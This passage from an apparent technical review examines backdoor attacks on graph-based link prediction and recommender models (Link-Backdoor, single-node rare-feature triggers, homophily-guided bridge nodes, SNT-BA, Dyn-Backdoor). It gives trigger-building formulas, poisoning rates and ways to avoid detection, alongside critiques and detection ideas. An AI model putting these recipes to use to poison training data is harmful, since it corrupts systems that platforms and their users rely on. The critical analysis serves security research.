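$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_g(i,j)} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_g(j,i)}\right)\ \text{for } i\neq j, \qquad g(i,i)=0.$$

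A link either exists or doesn't, so the attacker cannot take the small steps of ordinary gradient descent. The update uses only the sign of each gradient:

$$A_g^{*}(i,j) = F\big(A_g(i,j) - \mathrm{sign}(g(i,j))\big),$$

$$X_g^{*}(w,k) = F\Big(X_g(w,k) - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial X_g(w,k)}\Big)\Big).$$

Here $w$ is an injected node, $k$ is one of its features, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which is 1 when features are binary. The function $F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. If a link is absent and its gradient is −0.03, the update gives $0+1=1$ and adds the link. If the link is already there, the update gives 2, which $F$ clips to 1. Any positive gradient removes an existing link and has no effect on an absent one.

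Each update uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes every entry whose gradient has the right sign, however small the expected gain. On Cora, an injected node has 1,433 features, and if half of their gradients were negative, a single update would switch on about 700 words for one paper. The budget's limit $Q_X$ on features should prevent this, but neither the update rule nor the published algorithm includes a step for choosing which changes to keep. An attacker could stay within the limit by ranking the entries by gradient size, but Zheng and colleagues do not describe such a ranking.

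Changing everything at once also ignores how the links depend on each other. In the one-layer example of the previous section, a link from $w$ to $u$ doesn't affect the score unless $w$ also links to $v$. If both links are absent, the gradient for each is zero, so the update never adds either. Once one exists, the gradient points towards adding the other. A random starting structure is likely to contain only one of the two links, and repeated updates can then add the other.

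### Refreshing the trigger while the model trains

After building the trigger, the attacker attaches it to the chosen pairs, relabels them as linked, and starts backdoor training from the clean model. This training changes the model's weights, so a trigger fitted to the old weights may no longer fit the new ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore recompute the gradients and update the trigger at a fixed interval after 100 epochs. They do not include the interval in their list of settings.

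This refresh means the white-box attack requires more access than data poisoning. The attacker has to read the model's parameters during training and alter the training graph between epochs, which someone running the training could do but an outsider who uploads a dataset could not. The white-box version therefore fits a dishonest supplier of trained models better than the malicious shopper in the paper's example.

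The black-box version fits the shopper better. The attacker optimises the trigger against a surrogate trained on clean data, relabels the target pairs, and gives the victim the finished graph. At test time, the attacker in both versions connects the injected nodes to a new pair in the optimised pattern.

To support the attack theoretically, Zheng and colleagues use an appendix to substitute the poisoned matrices into the formulas for training a two-layer GCN and derive how the weights change. They conclude that the attacker can control the weights through the trigger. The derivation shows that the trigger enters the weight updates, as does everything else in the training graph. Only the experiments support the further claim that the trained model will respond to the trigger on new pairs and behave normally elsewhere.

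### What the attack achieved

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on five academic networks and five models, all with a two-layer GCN encoder. The first two models are the graph autoencoder (GAE) and its variational version (VGAE). ARGA and ARVGA extend them with a discriminator, a second network that pushes the embeddings towards a chosen distribution. The fifth, Graph InfoClust (GIC), also trains its embeddings to reflect clusters of nodes. In each run, the researchers injected two nodes, allowed at most five trigger links and used a poisoning ratio of 0.1. They used 85% of the links for training, 5% for validation and 10% for testing. The published figures are averages of five runs.

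Over the 25 combinations, the paper reports an average ASR of 83.03% and an average BPD of 4.14 percentage points. The BPD figure matches its main table, but the success rates there average 83.3%. Results varied widely, and the attack succeeded on only 50.61% of targets for GAE on CS, a computer-science network, but on all of them for GIC on Cora_ML, a variant of Cora. In the GIC case, however, the model's AUC on clean data fell by 18.10 points, from 93.5% to 75.4%, which an owner would almost certainly notice when comparing the model with a clean one.

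The next table summarises the results by network. Link density is calculated from the node and link counts that Zheng and colleagues list, and the averages are over the five models.

| Network | Links per node | Possible pairs that are linked | Lowest and highest ASR (%) | Average ASR (%) | Average BPD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 0.09% | 81.6 to 99.9 | 90.5 | 5.6 |
| Cora | 4.0 | 0.15% | 81.3 to 99.4 | 88.3 | 4.2 |
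| Pubmed | 4.5 | 0.02% | 76.8 to 88.0 | 83.5 | 3.1 |
| Cora_ML | 5.7 | 0.20% | 87.5 to 100.0 | 91.1 | 6.5 |
| CS | 35.7 | 0.19% | 50.6 to 68.7 | 63.2 | 1.3 |

Much of the damage to clean performance came from GIC, which lost 9.9 points of AUC on average, against 2.7 for the other four models. GIC also had the highest average success rate, 90.6%. On CS, the attack neither succeeded often nor reduced accuracy much. A backdoor's two goals, a high success rate and intact clean performance, thus seem to conflict here, and the paper's claim that Link-Backdoor does not affect normal performance is too strong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIC's clustering puts triggered pairs in the same cluster, which helps the attack, while the many triggers stop GIC from clustering the other nodes correctly. This is plausible, but they did not inspect the clusters or run GIC without its clustering objective.

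### Is sparsity the reason?

Zheng and colleagues inferred from the poor results on CS that the attack works better on sparser graphs, but their figures support this only weakly. Measured by edge density, the share of possible pairs that are linked, Cora_ML is the densest of the five networks and has the highest average success rate. Pubmed is by far the sparsest and comes fourth. The number of links per node fits better, because CS stands far apart from the rest, but the other four networks still show no clear order, so the explanation depends on CS alone.

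The number of links per node could matter because a node's other neighbours may dilute the trigger's effect, and a node in CS has 36 links on average. CS is also much larger than Cora, which could hurt the attack in another way. If all poisoned pairs share two injected nodes, as the reported share of injected nodes implies, a fixed poisoning ratio gives those nodes more links on a larger graph. Zheng and colleagues do not define the ratio's denominator. If it is the number of nodes, Cora would have about 270 poisoned pairs and CS about 1,800; if it is the number of training links, they would have about 460 and 28,000. Average success rates are near 90% on each of the three small networks, lower on Pubmed, and lowest on CS, which has the most links in total.

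Zheng and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio for VGAE and ARGA, and success peaked at around 5% to 10% on four networks. It fell at higher ratios, as one would expect if reuse weakens the injected nodes. On CS, though, success kept rising with the ratio, so reuse is probably not the main problem there. They again attribute the difference to density. They did not test the explanations separately, either by deleting random links from CS or by comparing well-connected and poorly connected targets within one network.

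Sun and colleagues also cite a test of Link-Backdoor against GAE on a large graph, the Physics network of 34,493 nodes. The 2022 preprint does not include this test. They report a 99.94% success rate for their own attack on this network, 60% higher than Link-Backdoor's. If they mean percentage points, Link-Backdoor succeeded on about 40% of targets. That is consistent with its success rate declining on large networks, though the result comes from a single model.

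### What node injection and gradients each contribute

Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack with existing nodes in place of the injected ones. The average success rate fell by 14.72 points to 68.31%, and the drop was especially clear for GAE. They attribute this to the existing nodes' own neighbours, whose features interfere with the trigger, while an injected node has only the links that the attacker gave it. The experiment does not isolate this cause. An attacker can set all the features of a new node, but it is unclear from the description of the variant whether the attacker could also rewrite those of existing nodes. If not, part of the gap comes from the choice of features. The injected nodes also have other neighbours if hundreds of poisoned pairs share them.

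The ablation also helps interpret the comparison with other attacks. GTA and the random-subgraph baseline, ERB, build their triggers from nodes already in the graph. Zheng and colleagues also built two variants of their attack that inject nodes without using gradients. One chooses links and features at random. The other uses particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a population of candidate triggers and moves them towards the best ones found so far. It used 200 candidates and 50 rounds per update.

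| Method | Average ASR (%) | Average BPD (points) | Seconds per update, Cora | Seconds per update, CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERB | 56.0 | 4.2 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| GTA | 62.1 | 7.4 | 30.2 | 5,181.9 |
| Random links and features | 61.4 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Particle swarm | 79.5 | 4.5 | 19.1 | 864.8 |
| Link-Backdoor | 83.3 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 17.2 |

Link-Backdoor is 21 points ahead of GTA on average, but its lead shrinks by about 15 points when it, like GTA, has to use existing nodes. Much of the lead therefore comes from node injection. The swarm search came within four points of Link-Backdoor without using gradients, and did better when attacking ARVGA on Citeseer, although Zheng and colleagues credit gradients with finding better triggers. The results are good evidence for optimising the trigger by some method, but using gradients rather than another optimiser mainly saves time and adds little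 to the success rate.

Even the random trigger succeeded on 61% of targets, and for models other than GIC, the mean score of Link-Backdoor's successful targets was only between 0.55 and 0.71, so the success rates are weaker evidence of a learned backdoor than they seem. Link-Backdoor also had the lowest average BPD, which the paper presents as evidence of concealment, but it was only about 0.05 points lower than ERB's.

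### Transfer from a surrogate

In the black-box experiments, each model in turn served as the surrogate and the others as victims. The average ASR was only 2.77 points lower than in the white-box setting. In several cases, a trigger optimised on a surrogate worked better than one optimised on the victim. Against VGAE on Cora_ML, triggers made with GAE, ARGA and ARVGA had ASRs 1.86, 0.69 and 3.58 points higher, respectively, than the trigger made with VGAE itself. GIC was at least as vulnerable to other models' triggers as to its own, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that its complicated clustering makes its gradients poorly suited to optimising triggers.

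The small loss suggests that the white-box attack barely needs access to the victim's parameters, its least realistic requirement. If a trigger fitted to another model works nearly as well, refreshing the trigger as the victim's weights change can't matter much either. But the surrogates closely resemble the victims. All have a two-layer GCN encoder, and all except GIC are variations on one autoencoder with the same layer sizes. Zheng and colleagues attribute the good transfer to well-performing models making similar predictions, but they did not measure that similarity. On node labels, Liu and Li found that triggers transferred well between architectures but badly between training methods. The link prediction experiments include too few kinds of model to show whether the same is true for links.

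The surrogate must be reasonably well trained. When Zheng and colleagues trained it on clean data for fewer epochs before the optimisation, the triggers became weaker. They said they would also test how the number of modified features affects the attack, but their sensitivity experiments vary only the poisoning ratio and the length of clean training. It is therefore still unknown how many unusual features the injected nodes need, although this number determines how odd the nodes look.

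### Running time and scale

The timings in the table come from a desktop computer with one graphics card. On CS, an update took 86 minutes with GTA and 17 seconds with Link-Backdoor, which was about 300 times faster. On Cora, it was about 70 times faster. GTA is slow because each update trains a generator over many iterations, while Link-Backdoor computes its gradients once. The poisoning ratio made little difference to the time. These times cover only trigger optimisation, and the attacker also needs time for the clean training and for every refresh.

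Later work by Sun and colleagues criticises Link-Backdoor for the computation its gradients require and for its dense trigger, which they consider easy to detect. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (2025) adds that gradient optimisation scales poorly to large graphs.

At the sizes tested, 17 seconds is no obstacle, but the growth in update time is more worrying. CS has about seven times as many nodes as Cora, and an update takes 39 times as long. This is close to quadratic growth, as expected from models that score every pair of nodes. At that rate, one update on a graph with a million nodes would take about ten hours, and storing scores for its trillion node pairs would become a problem sooner. An attacker could probably avoid most of this computation and storage by computing gradients only on the neighbourhood of the target pairs, but Zheng and colleagues did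 not try it.

The papers that criticise Link-Backdoor's success on large graphs all rely on figures from one research group. Zheng and colleagues published their code, but Sun and colleagues took the success rates from the original paper instead of running the attack again, as did *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction*. The agreement between these papers about Link-Backdoor's performance is therefore not a replication.

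### Models that ignore node features

Zheng and colleagues also attacked two older methods, DeepWalk and node2vec. Both take random walks along a graph's links and give similar embeddings to nodes that appear near each other in the walks. A separate neural network then predicts links from the embeddings. Neither method uses node features, so an injected node can influence the model only through its links, and optimising its features has no effect.

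| Model and network | ASR (%) | AUC of clean model (%) | AUC after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, Cora | 53.0 | 87.5 | 62.6 |
| DeepWalk, Citeseer | 46.7 | 87.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepWalk, Pubmed | 43.4 | 86.8 | 74.1 |
| node2vec, Cora | 53.3 | 86.7 | 64.8 |
| node2vec, Citeseer | 44.9 | 85.1 | 74.4 |
| node2vec, Pubmed | 45.2 | 88.5 | 74.0 |

The attack succeeded on about 48% of targets, and the AUC fell by between 11 and 25 points. (The paper gives 64.76 as both the AUC and the mean confidence for node2vec on Cora, so one of them may be a copying error.) Zheng and colleagues conclude that Link-Backdoor can attack these methods too. The attack does damage them, but the result is closer to ordinary poisoning than to a backdoor, because the trigger fails on about half the pairs and the models visibly lose accuracy on clean data.

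They say accuracy falls because these methods depend more on the graph's structure. Shared injected nodes would make this worse. Two new nodes with links to several hundred papers would be hubs in a network as small as Cora, and random walks through them would bring unrelated papers together. The paper does not report how the walks changed, so this is a guess.

### Making a link disappear

Zheng and colleagues concede that Link-Backdoor cannot hide a link, so it could not make a fraud-detection system overlook a connection between two accounts. The loss does not cause this limit, since the attacker could set $T=0$. The gradient then changes sign, and the update removes every trigger link that raises the score. In the one-layer example a shared neighbour can only raise the score, so the optimisation would remove the trigger's links. With a trained two-layer model, an attacker might be able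 to hide a link by finding features that push the two embeddings in different directions, but the paper reports no such trigger.

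## Triggers built without gradients

The swarm search uses no gradients and did nearly as well as Link-Backdoor. Sun and colleagues dropped the optimisation altogether. Their trigger is a single new node whose features are based on how often each feature occurs in the graph, so the attacker needs neither the victim's parameters nor a surrogate model. The attack takes little computation, but the trigger node can end up with far more links than its neighbours. A later attack avoids this by giving each poisoned pair its own new node, and another applies the single-node trigger to recommender systems.

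### One node with the rarest features

The attack requires binary features, such as the words in a paper. The attacker first counts how many nodes have each feature $j$:

$$\alpha_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} X_{ij}.$$

The new node $w$ gets only the $k$ features with the lowest counts. Sun and colleagues set $k$ as a percentage of the total number of features. At 1%, the trigger has 84 features on Physics and 14 on Cora. Nodes in Cora are papers and features are words, so the trigger there is a paper containing only the 14 rarest words in the vocabulary.

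The attacker then chooses which pairs to poison. Each unlinked pair gets a score equal to the number of features that its two endpoints have:

$$\mathrm{Score}(u,v) = \lVert x_u\rVert_1 + \lVert x_v\rVert_1.$$

With a poisoning rate $p$, the attacker takes the $pN$ pairs with the lowest scores. Sun and colleagues reason that endpoints with few features interfere less with what the model learns about the trigger. Physics has about 595 million pairs, but the attacker can find the lowest sums by sorting the nodes by their number of features instead of scoring every pair.

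Finally, the attacker links $w$ to both endpoints of every chosen pair and adds a false link between the endpoints. The victim trains a model on this graph. To activate the backdoor, the attacker links $w$ to two other unlinked nodes, and the model should then predict a link between them.

Sun and colleagues chose rare features by analogy with an earlier backdoor on whole-graph classification, where rare or absent substructures made the best triggers. A more direct reason may lie in the first layer of a GCN, where each feature has its own row of weights in $W_0$ and training fits that row only through the nodes that have the feature. Few ordinary papers contain a rare word, so the poisoned pairs strongly influence its weights. The model can then learn a strong response to the trigger with little effect on its other predictions.

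Larger weights could also offset the dilution from reuse. In the one-layer example, going from two links to 54 made the trigger's effect on the inner product about 18 times smaller. The inner product grows with the square of the weights, so training would have to make the trigger's weights about 4.3 times larger to compensate.

The attacker still needs to read the whole training graph to count the features, and the attack assumes the transductive setting.

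### How few poisoned pairs are enough

Sun and colleagues attacked GAE, VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA on Cora, Citeseer, CS and Physics, and averaged five runs. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR ranged from 88.2% to 99.9%, and the BPD from −1.30 to 0.59 points. For GAE on Physics, their ASR was 61 percentage points higher than Link-Backdoor's, even though Link-Backdoor used a poisoning rate of 10%.

The next table shows how success depends on the poisoning rate for GAE, which was among the easiest models to attack, and ARVGA, which was usually the hardest. The numbers of pairs follow from each network's size, and the numbers of links are the maximum for the trigger node, at two per pair.

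| Poisoning rate | Cora: pairs (links) | Cora: ASR, GAE / ARVGA (%) | Physics: pairs (links) | Physics: ASR, GAE / ARVGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 (10) | 95.4 / 74.8 | 69 (138) | 98.7 / 93.2 |
| 0.5% | 14 (28) | 98.8 / 79.8 | 172 (344) | 99.8 / 96.3 |
| 1% | 27 (54) | 99.0 / 88.2 | 345 (690) | 99.9 / 97.1 |
| 2% | 54 (108) | 99.5 / 91.8 | 690 (1,380) | 100.0 / 98.1 |
| 5% | 135 (270) | 99.8 / 94.7 | 1,725 (3,450) | 100.0 / 98.5 |

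Five poisoned pairs were enough for a 95% success rate against GAE on Cora, and 27 times as many added only four points. Five examples are very few to learn a general rule from, so the trigger probably succeeds partly because it acts as an ordinary shared neighbour. Sun and colleagues did not test the trigger on a clean model, so the size of this effect is unknown. For ARVGA on Cora, more poisoning added 20 points, which is better evidence that the model learned something from the poisoned pairs.

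Trigger size had a similar effect. With 0.2% of the features (three words on Cora), the attack succeeded on 94.3% of targets for GAE and 66.5% for ARVGA. With 5% (72 words), it succeeded on 99.7% and 99.2%. Against ARVGA, adding features helped more than adding poisoned pairs, and it requires no extra links. The BPD barely changed with trigger size.

Some of the figures for CS look unreliable. At poisoning rates of 2% and 5%, they nearly repeat those for Citeseer, and for ARVGA the ASR and BPD match to the second decimal. The trigger-size experiment shows the same overlap. Independent experiments on two very different networks would hardly match this closely, so a copying error is likely. The results at 1% do not have this problem.

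Sun and colleagues also compared their scoring rule with choosing pairs at random, at a poisoning rate of 1% and a trigger size of 0.5%. Scoring gave clearly higher success rates on CS and Physics and slightly higher ones on the two small networks. They explain that most nodes in the small networks have few features, so a random choice finds suitable pairs anyway.

Another possible explanation is that scoring helped by reducing the trigger's number of links, which limits dilution. A node with very few features has a low score with almost any other such node, so the same nodes can recur in many of the chosen pairs. On Physics, 27 nodes form 351 pairs, which could supply nearly all the 345 poisoned pairs. The trigger would then need only about 27 links, whereas random selection would give it close to 690. A comparison that held the trigger's number of links constant would separate the two explanations.

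### Is one node harder to notice?

Sun and colleagues call their attack stealthier than Link-Backdoor because it uses one node instead of a dense subgraph. They support this with the low poisoning rate and the small loss of AUC, but they did not run any method for detecting triggers, so the claim depends on what a defender would look for.

Using one injected node instead of two makes the attack harder to notice for a defender who counts changes to the graph. For the 27 pairs on Cora, the single node needs 54 links, whereas two shared nodes with Link-Backdoor's five-link pattern would need up to 109. In practice, much of the reduction comes from the lower poisoning rate, since poisoning 10% of Cora with the five-link pattern could take more than a thousand links.

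A defender who looks at individual nodes would find the trigger more easily. On Cora, a trigger with 54 links has over 13 times the average. On Physics, the average is about 14 and the trigger could have 690, or 48 times as many. Both are far above *GANI*'s cap of twice the average. A high degree alone doesn't prove manipulation, because citation networks contain a few heavily cited papers, but a defender could check the nodes with the most links first.

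These link counts are upper limits, because the chosen pairs may share endpoints. Shared endpoints make the hub smaller, but they also concentrate the false links in an unusually dense cluster. If the 27 pairs on Cora involve only eight papers, the false links join all but one pair of those papers, and the trigger links to all eight. The resulting nine-node cluster has 35 of the 36 possible links, in a network where most papers have only a handful of links.

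The trigger's features are also suspicious. The trigger has only rare words and its neighbours have few words, so they will seldom share any, and their cosine similarity will usually be close to zero. Pruning links between dissimilar nodes, the defence that nearly stopped GTA on node labels, would remove most of the trigger's links. It could also remove the false links, because two papers with very few words each are unlikely to have many in common.

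An attacker who wants to avoid detection can choose a lower poisoning rate. At 0.2% on Cora, the trigger needs at most ten links, slightly above *GANI*'s cap, and the attack still succeeded on 95% of targets for GAE. This setting supports the claim of stealth much better than the 1% rate that Sun and colleagues use for their main comparison. It helps less on larger graphs, since 0.2% of Physics could still mean 138 links.

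### Avoiding the false links

The false links between existing nodes are the least realistic part of the attack for an outsider. CL-Link, a clean-label attack, avoids them by attaching subgraph triggers to training pairs without changing their link labels. An attacker who wants links to appear poisons pairs that are already linked, and so only needs to inject nodes, both in training and at test time.

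As with node labels, the difficulty is that the model can already predict a real link from other information, so it doesn't need to rely much on the trigger. The equivalent of BA-Logic's remedy would be to poison real links to which a clean model gives low scores.

### A separate bridge for every pair

*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* keeps the false links but removes the hub. The attacker gives each poisoned pair its own new bridge node, linked only to the two endpoints. The attacker also gives each bridge node features that fit its surroundings, which is why the attack is named after homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other.

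To choose these features, the attacker takes the two endpoints and all their neighbours, and counts how many of these nodes have each feature $\ell$. If the count is $c_\ell$, the bridge gets the feature with probability

$$P_\ell = \max\left(\frac{\log(1+c_\ell)}{\max_m \log(1+c_m)},\; 0.3\cdot \mathbf{1}[c_\ell>0]\right).$$

The logarithm reduces the dominance of very common features. The second term gives any feature present in the neighbourhood at least a 30% chance of selection, while absent features have none. In the paper's example of ten nodes and six features, feature counts of 10, 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0 give selection probabilities of 1.00, 0.81, 0.67, 0.58, 0.30 and 0.

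A bridge made this way has the same kinds of features as the nodes around it, but it tends to have too many. In the example, the ten nodes have 2.4 features each on average, while the expected number for the bridge is 3.4. The difference would be larger with text data, because a word that appears in one of ten neighbouring papers has at least a 30% chance of appearing in the bridge, which is at least three times the local rate. A defender could look for new nodes with two links and unusually long word lists.

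The attacker uses a proxy model, a GAE trained on the clean graph, to select the lowest-scoring pairs from the unlinked pairs sampled for training. The idea is that the model must learn a strong rule to overcome the low scores it would otherwise give these pairs. Training the proxy uses gradients, so only the construction of the trigger is gradient-free. The proxy is not essential, since selecting pairs at random on Citeseer lowered the success rate by only 2.2 points on average.

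The default budget is 1% of the training links, which means many new nodes on a large network. The next table shows how many nodes this budget implies and the paper's measured ASR for both attacks, averaged over GAE, VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA. The ASR for each model is the mean of ten runs.

| Network | Links per node | Bridge nodes at 1% (share of existing nodes) | Single-node attack, ASR (%) | Homophily-guided attack, ASR (%) |
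|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 40 (1.2%) | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Cora | 4.0 | 46 (1.7%) | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 377 (1.9%) | 90.1 | 91.9 |
| CS | 8.9 | 696 (3.8%) | 77.2 | 83.1 |
| Physics | 14.4 | 2,108 (6.1%) | 66.7 | 78.3 |

On the three sparser networks, the two attacks are within about two and a half points of each other, roughly the standard deviation between runs. The homophily-guided attack clearly leads only on CS and Physics. On Physics, it does so by adding more than 2,000 fake nodes, while the single-node attack adds one. Which attack is less conspicuous depends on whether it is harder to create accounts or to give one account many links. A platform that verifies new accounts would stop the homophily-guided attack more easily than the single-node attack.

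### Why success falls on some networks

The single-node attack did worse in these experiments than in Sun and colleagues'. Its success rate against GAE was 64.7% instead of 99.9% on Physics, and 87.7% instead of 99.0% on Cora. The experiments differ in several ways, including that the later models have 64-dimensional embeddings instead of 16-dimensional ones and the later paper sets its budget as a share of training links. If the later paper applied that budget to the single-node attack, the trigger on Physics could have had over 4,200 links instead of 690.

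A difference in how the attacks chose their pairs may matter even more. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* lists the single-node attack as selecting its targets at random and cites an earlier paper by two of the same researchers. If its reimplementation used random selection, it left out the scoring rule. In Sun and colleagues' own tests, random selection hurt the attack mainly on CS and Physics, the two networks where the reimplementation did worst. The later paper therefore doesn't show that the complete single-node attack fails on large graphs.

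Zheng and colleagues attributed Link-Backdoor's poor results on CS to the network's density. Both they and Sun and colleagues list 327,576 links for CS, but the homophily paper lists 81,894, exactly a quarter as many. The ratio suggests that the larger figure counts the same links several times. If so, a node in CS has about nine links on average, not 36, and CS is much less of an outlier than it seemed.

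Even so, the new results support a version of the density explanation. Both attacks become less successful as the average number of links per node rises, in the same order across all five networks. Graph size does not explain the drop, because the homophily-guided attack did nine points worse on CS than on Pubmed, which has a similar number of nodes. Reuse does not explain it either, because each bridge always has two links. A more likely cause is that the endpoints' own neighbours dilute the bridge's contribution. The single-node attack's success falls further on the dense networks, which is consistent with additional dilution from its many links. Five networks are too few to confirm this explanation, and they also differ in their features.

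### How much the poisoning adds

The homophily paper tests the bridge on a model trained on clean data, attaching it only at test time, which the earlier work on link backdoors does not do. Compared with this test, poisoning the training data raised the success rate by only about 5% to 9% across the networks and models. For GAE on Cora, where the full attack reached 91.3%, the same bridges would therefore have succeeded against a clean model on roughly 82% to 87% of targets.

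The high success rate without poisoning is better evidence that the attack is mostly evasion than it is for the paper's conclusion that the trigger is robust. To gain the extra points that poisoning provides, the attacker has to add 46 fake nodes and 46 false links to Cora before training, and then still add a bridge for every target. An attacker who skipped the poisoning would lose little and would not need to touch the training data.

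The trigger's design makes this result unsurprising. A backdoor needs a recognisable pattern, but each bridge has different features, so the poisoned pairs have little in common except a shared neighbour that resembles both endpoints. The model already learns from clean training data that such a neighbour makes a link likely. The paper attributes the low BPD to the fact that a pair with a bridge is easy to fit and needs only small changes to the weights. This is hard to reconcile with its argument for choosing low-scoring pairs, which is that the model must override what it has learned.

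The bridge's features still affect the success rate. When the bridges on Citeseer had random features, the success rate fell by 10.4 points on average, to about 83%. These random bridges had the average number of features per node, to make the comparison fair. But the sampled bridges probably have more features than average, so part of the gap may come from the number of features rather than their similarity to the neighbourhood. A related test suggests that the number has some effect. When the guaranteed chance, normally 30%, was raised from 10% to 40%, the bridges had more features and the success rate for GAE rose from 91.5% to 93.7%.

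The attack also worked with other encoders on Citeseer. It succeeded on 96% to 98% of targets with a GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and on 85% to 87% with GraphSAGE. The paper suggests that a GAT amplifies the bridge's influence, while GraphSAGE uses only a sample of neighbours and may miss the bridge. Neither explanation requires a backdoor, and the paper does not report how well the bridges worked on these encoders without poisoning.

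Activation needs more information than in the single-node attack because the attacker must read the features around each new target to build a bridge that fits. Sun and colleagues' trigger node can stay the same for every pair. But a defender who finds one bridge disrupts only one attack, while deleting the shared node removes the trigger from every pair, at least until the attacker opens another account.

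### One fake user in a recommender system

In a recommender system, the predicted links join users to items such as books or restaurants. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents its attack, SNT-BA, as the first backdoor on such systems. The attacker wants a set of target items recommended to a chosen group of users. The trigger is one fake user who interacts with all the target items.

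This node is a fake user, and links only join users to items, so it attaches only to the item in each target pair. A trigger attached to one end of a pair has to align with the embedding at the other end, and SNT-BA deliberately creates that alignment. The targeted users have similar tastes, so one fake user who resembles them can pull an item's embedding towards all of theirs.

SNT-BA also uses a single node as its trigger, but builds it with gradients. A small neural network generates the fake user's features from the average representation of the target items. This network trains together with LightGCN, a recommender model that drops a GCN's node features and spreads learned embeddings along the links. One loss trains the model to rank the target items above competing items for the targeted users when the trigger is present.

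To make the trigger effective, training with this loss tends to push the candidate items away from the targeted users when the trigger is absent. On the Yelp data, the items' exposure before activation fell from 11.8% to 6.3%, a drop that a seller or the platform might notice. Adding a second loss, which keeps the candidate items near their usual positions relative to other items, raised it back to 10.0%.

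Li and colleagues tested the attack on data from Yelp, Gowalla, Amazon and MovieLens, with 20 target items and lists of ten recommendations. It succeeded for at least 99% of the targeted users on every dataset. The best competing method, AutoAttack, reached 81% to 87% and added fake users equal to 10% of the targeted group. Li and colleagues' single fake user is also inconspicuous because it has only 20 links, while the average per user ranges from 22 on MovieLens to 57 on Amazon. The attack avoids the hub problem of Sun and colleagues' trigger because the attacker needs one link per item and chooses only a few items.

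The outcome is harder to hide. Li and colleagues report coverage rates from 71% on Yelp to 92% on Gowalla. These figures presumably give the share of each recommendation list that target items fill, since a list of ten could show at most half of the 20 target items. On Gowalla, about nine of a targeted user's ten recommendations would then come from the attacker, whereas an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would aim for one or two.

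Recommendation quality also fell more than the paper's summary suggests. Li and colleagues state that the hit rate, which measures how well the top 20 recommendations match items the user chose, fell by no more than 5%. That is true in percentage points, but in relative terms the activated attack lowered the hit rate by 4.9% on Yelp, 6.1% on Gowalla, 15.1% on Amazon and 3.7% on MovieLens. On Amazon, the hit rate was already 7.9% lower before the attacker inserted the trigger, a drop that a platform monitoring quality might investigate.

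The greatest obstacle for a real attacker is access to training, because the trigger generator and the recommender train together. The attacker must either control the training process or supply the finished model. An outsider could open an account and interact with 20 items, but could not set that account's embedding, which LightGCN learns. Li and colleagues describe LightGCN as a surrogate but do not report transferring the attack to a recommender that someone else trained. They also tried larger triggers, in which the fake user interacts with up to 20 fake items, but these barely increased the coverage and also spread false information to unrelated users.

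## Triggers spread over a sequence of snapshots

The attacks described so far place their triggers in one fixed graph. If a platform stores its network as a sequence of snapshots, the trigger can also change from one snapshot to the next. *Dyn-Backdoor* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first backdoor of this kind, and a journal version followed in 2024. The preprint appeared a year before Link-Backdoor, so Zheng and colleagues' claim to the first backdoor on link prediction holds only for static graphs.

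In Dyn-Backdoor, the attacker changes links among a fixed set of nodes instead of injecting new ones. This requires more control over existing data than opening fake accounts does. Unlike Link-Backdoor, however, the attack can make a model miss a real link as well as predict a false one.

### Models that predict the next snapshot

The models under attack take the last $T$ snapshots and predict the adjacency matrix of the next one:

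$$\hat{A}_k = f(G_{k-T},\,\dots,\,G_{k-1}).$$

Every snapshot has the same $N$ nodes, and only the links differ. One of the five models, E-LSTM-D, comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *E-LSTM-D*. Its encoder first compresses each snapshot. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then reads the compressed snapshots in order and updates a running memory:

$$C_k = \phi_k * C_{k-1} + i_k * \tilde{C}_k.$$

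The forget gate $\phi_k$ sets how much of the old memory remains, and the input gate $i_k$ sets how much of the new information $\tilde{C}_k$ enters. Both take values between 0 and 1. A decoder turns the LSTM's output into a score for every pair of nodes, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a predicted link. The other four models, DDNE, DynAE, DynRNN and DynAERNN, combine autoencoders and recurrent networks in other ways.

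Unlike the graph autoencoder, these models take only links as input, so an attacker has no node features to optimise. E-LSTM-D also does not use message passing. Its first layer has separate weights for each node, so it can learn that a link to a particular node makes some future link less likely, whereas in the one-layer example of a static model, a shared neighbour could only raise a score. This may be why a trigger can hide links here.

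The fixed layer sizes also make node injection harder. E-LSTM-D has one output unit per node, so adding a node to the trained model requires rebuilding part of it. An attacker using fake accounts would have to open them before the owner built the model and leave them idle until the attack. Chen, Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

### How the attacker builds the trigger

Dyn-Backdoor's trigger is a sequence of $T$ small subgraphs, one for each snapshot in the model's input. To build it, the attacker needs part of the training data, the ability to change links during training, and the model's gradients, which makes this a white-box attack. The attack starts from a model that has already trained for 100 epochs.

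A trigger generator proposes the subgraphs. It has the same encoder, LSTM and decoder design as E-LSTM-D, and its LSTM lets the pattern vary over time. It outputs values between 0 and 1 that describe possible links. The generator's input is all zeros, although Chen, Xiong and colleagues call it noise. The variety among triggers must therefore come from the generator's changing weights.

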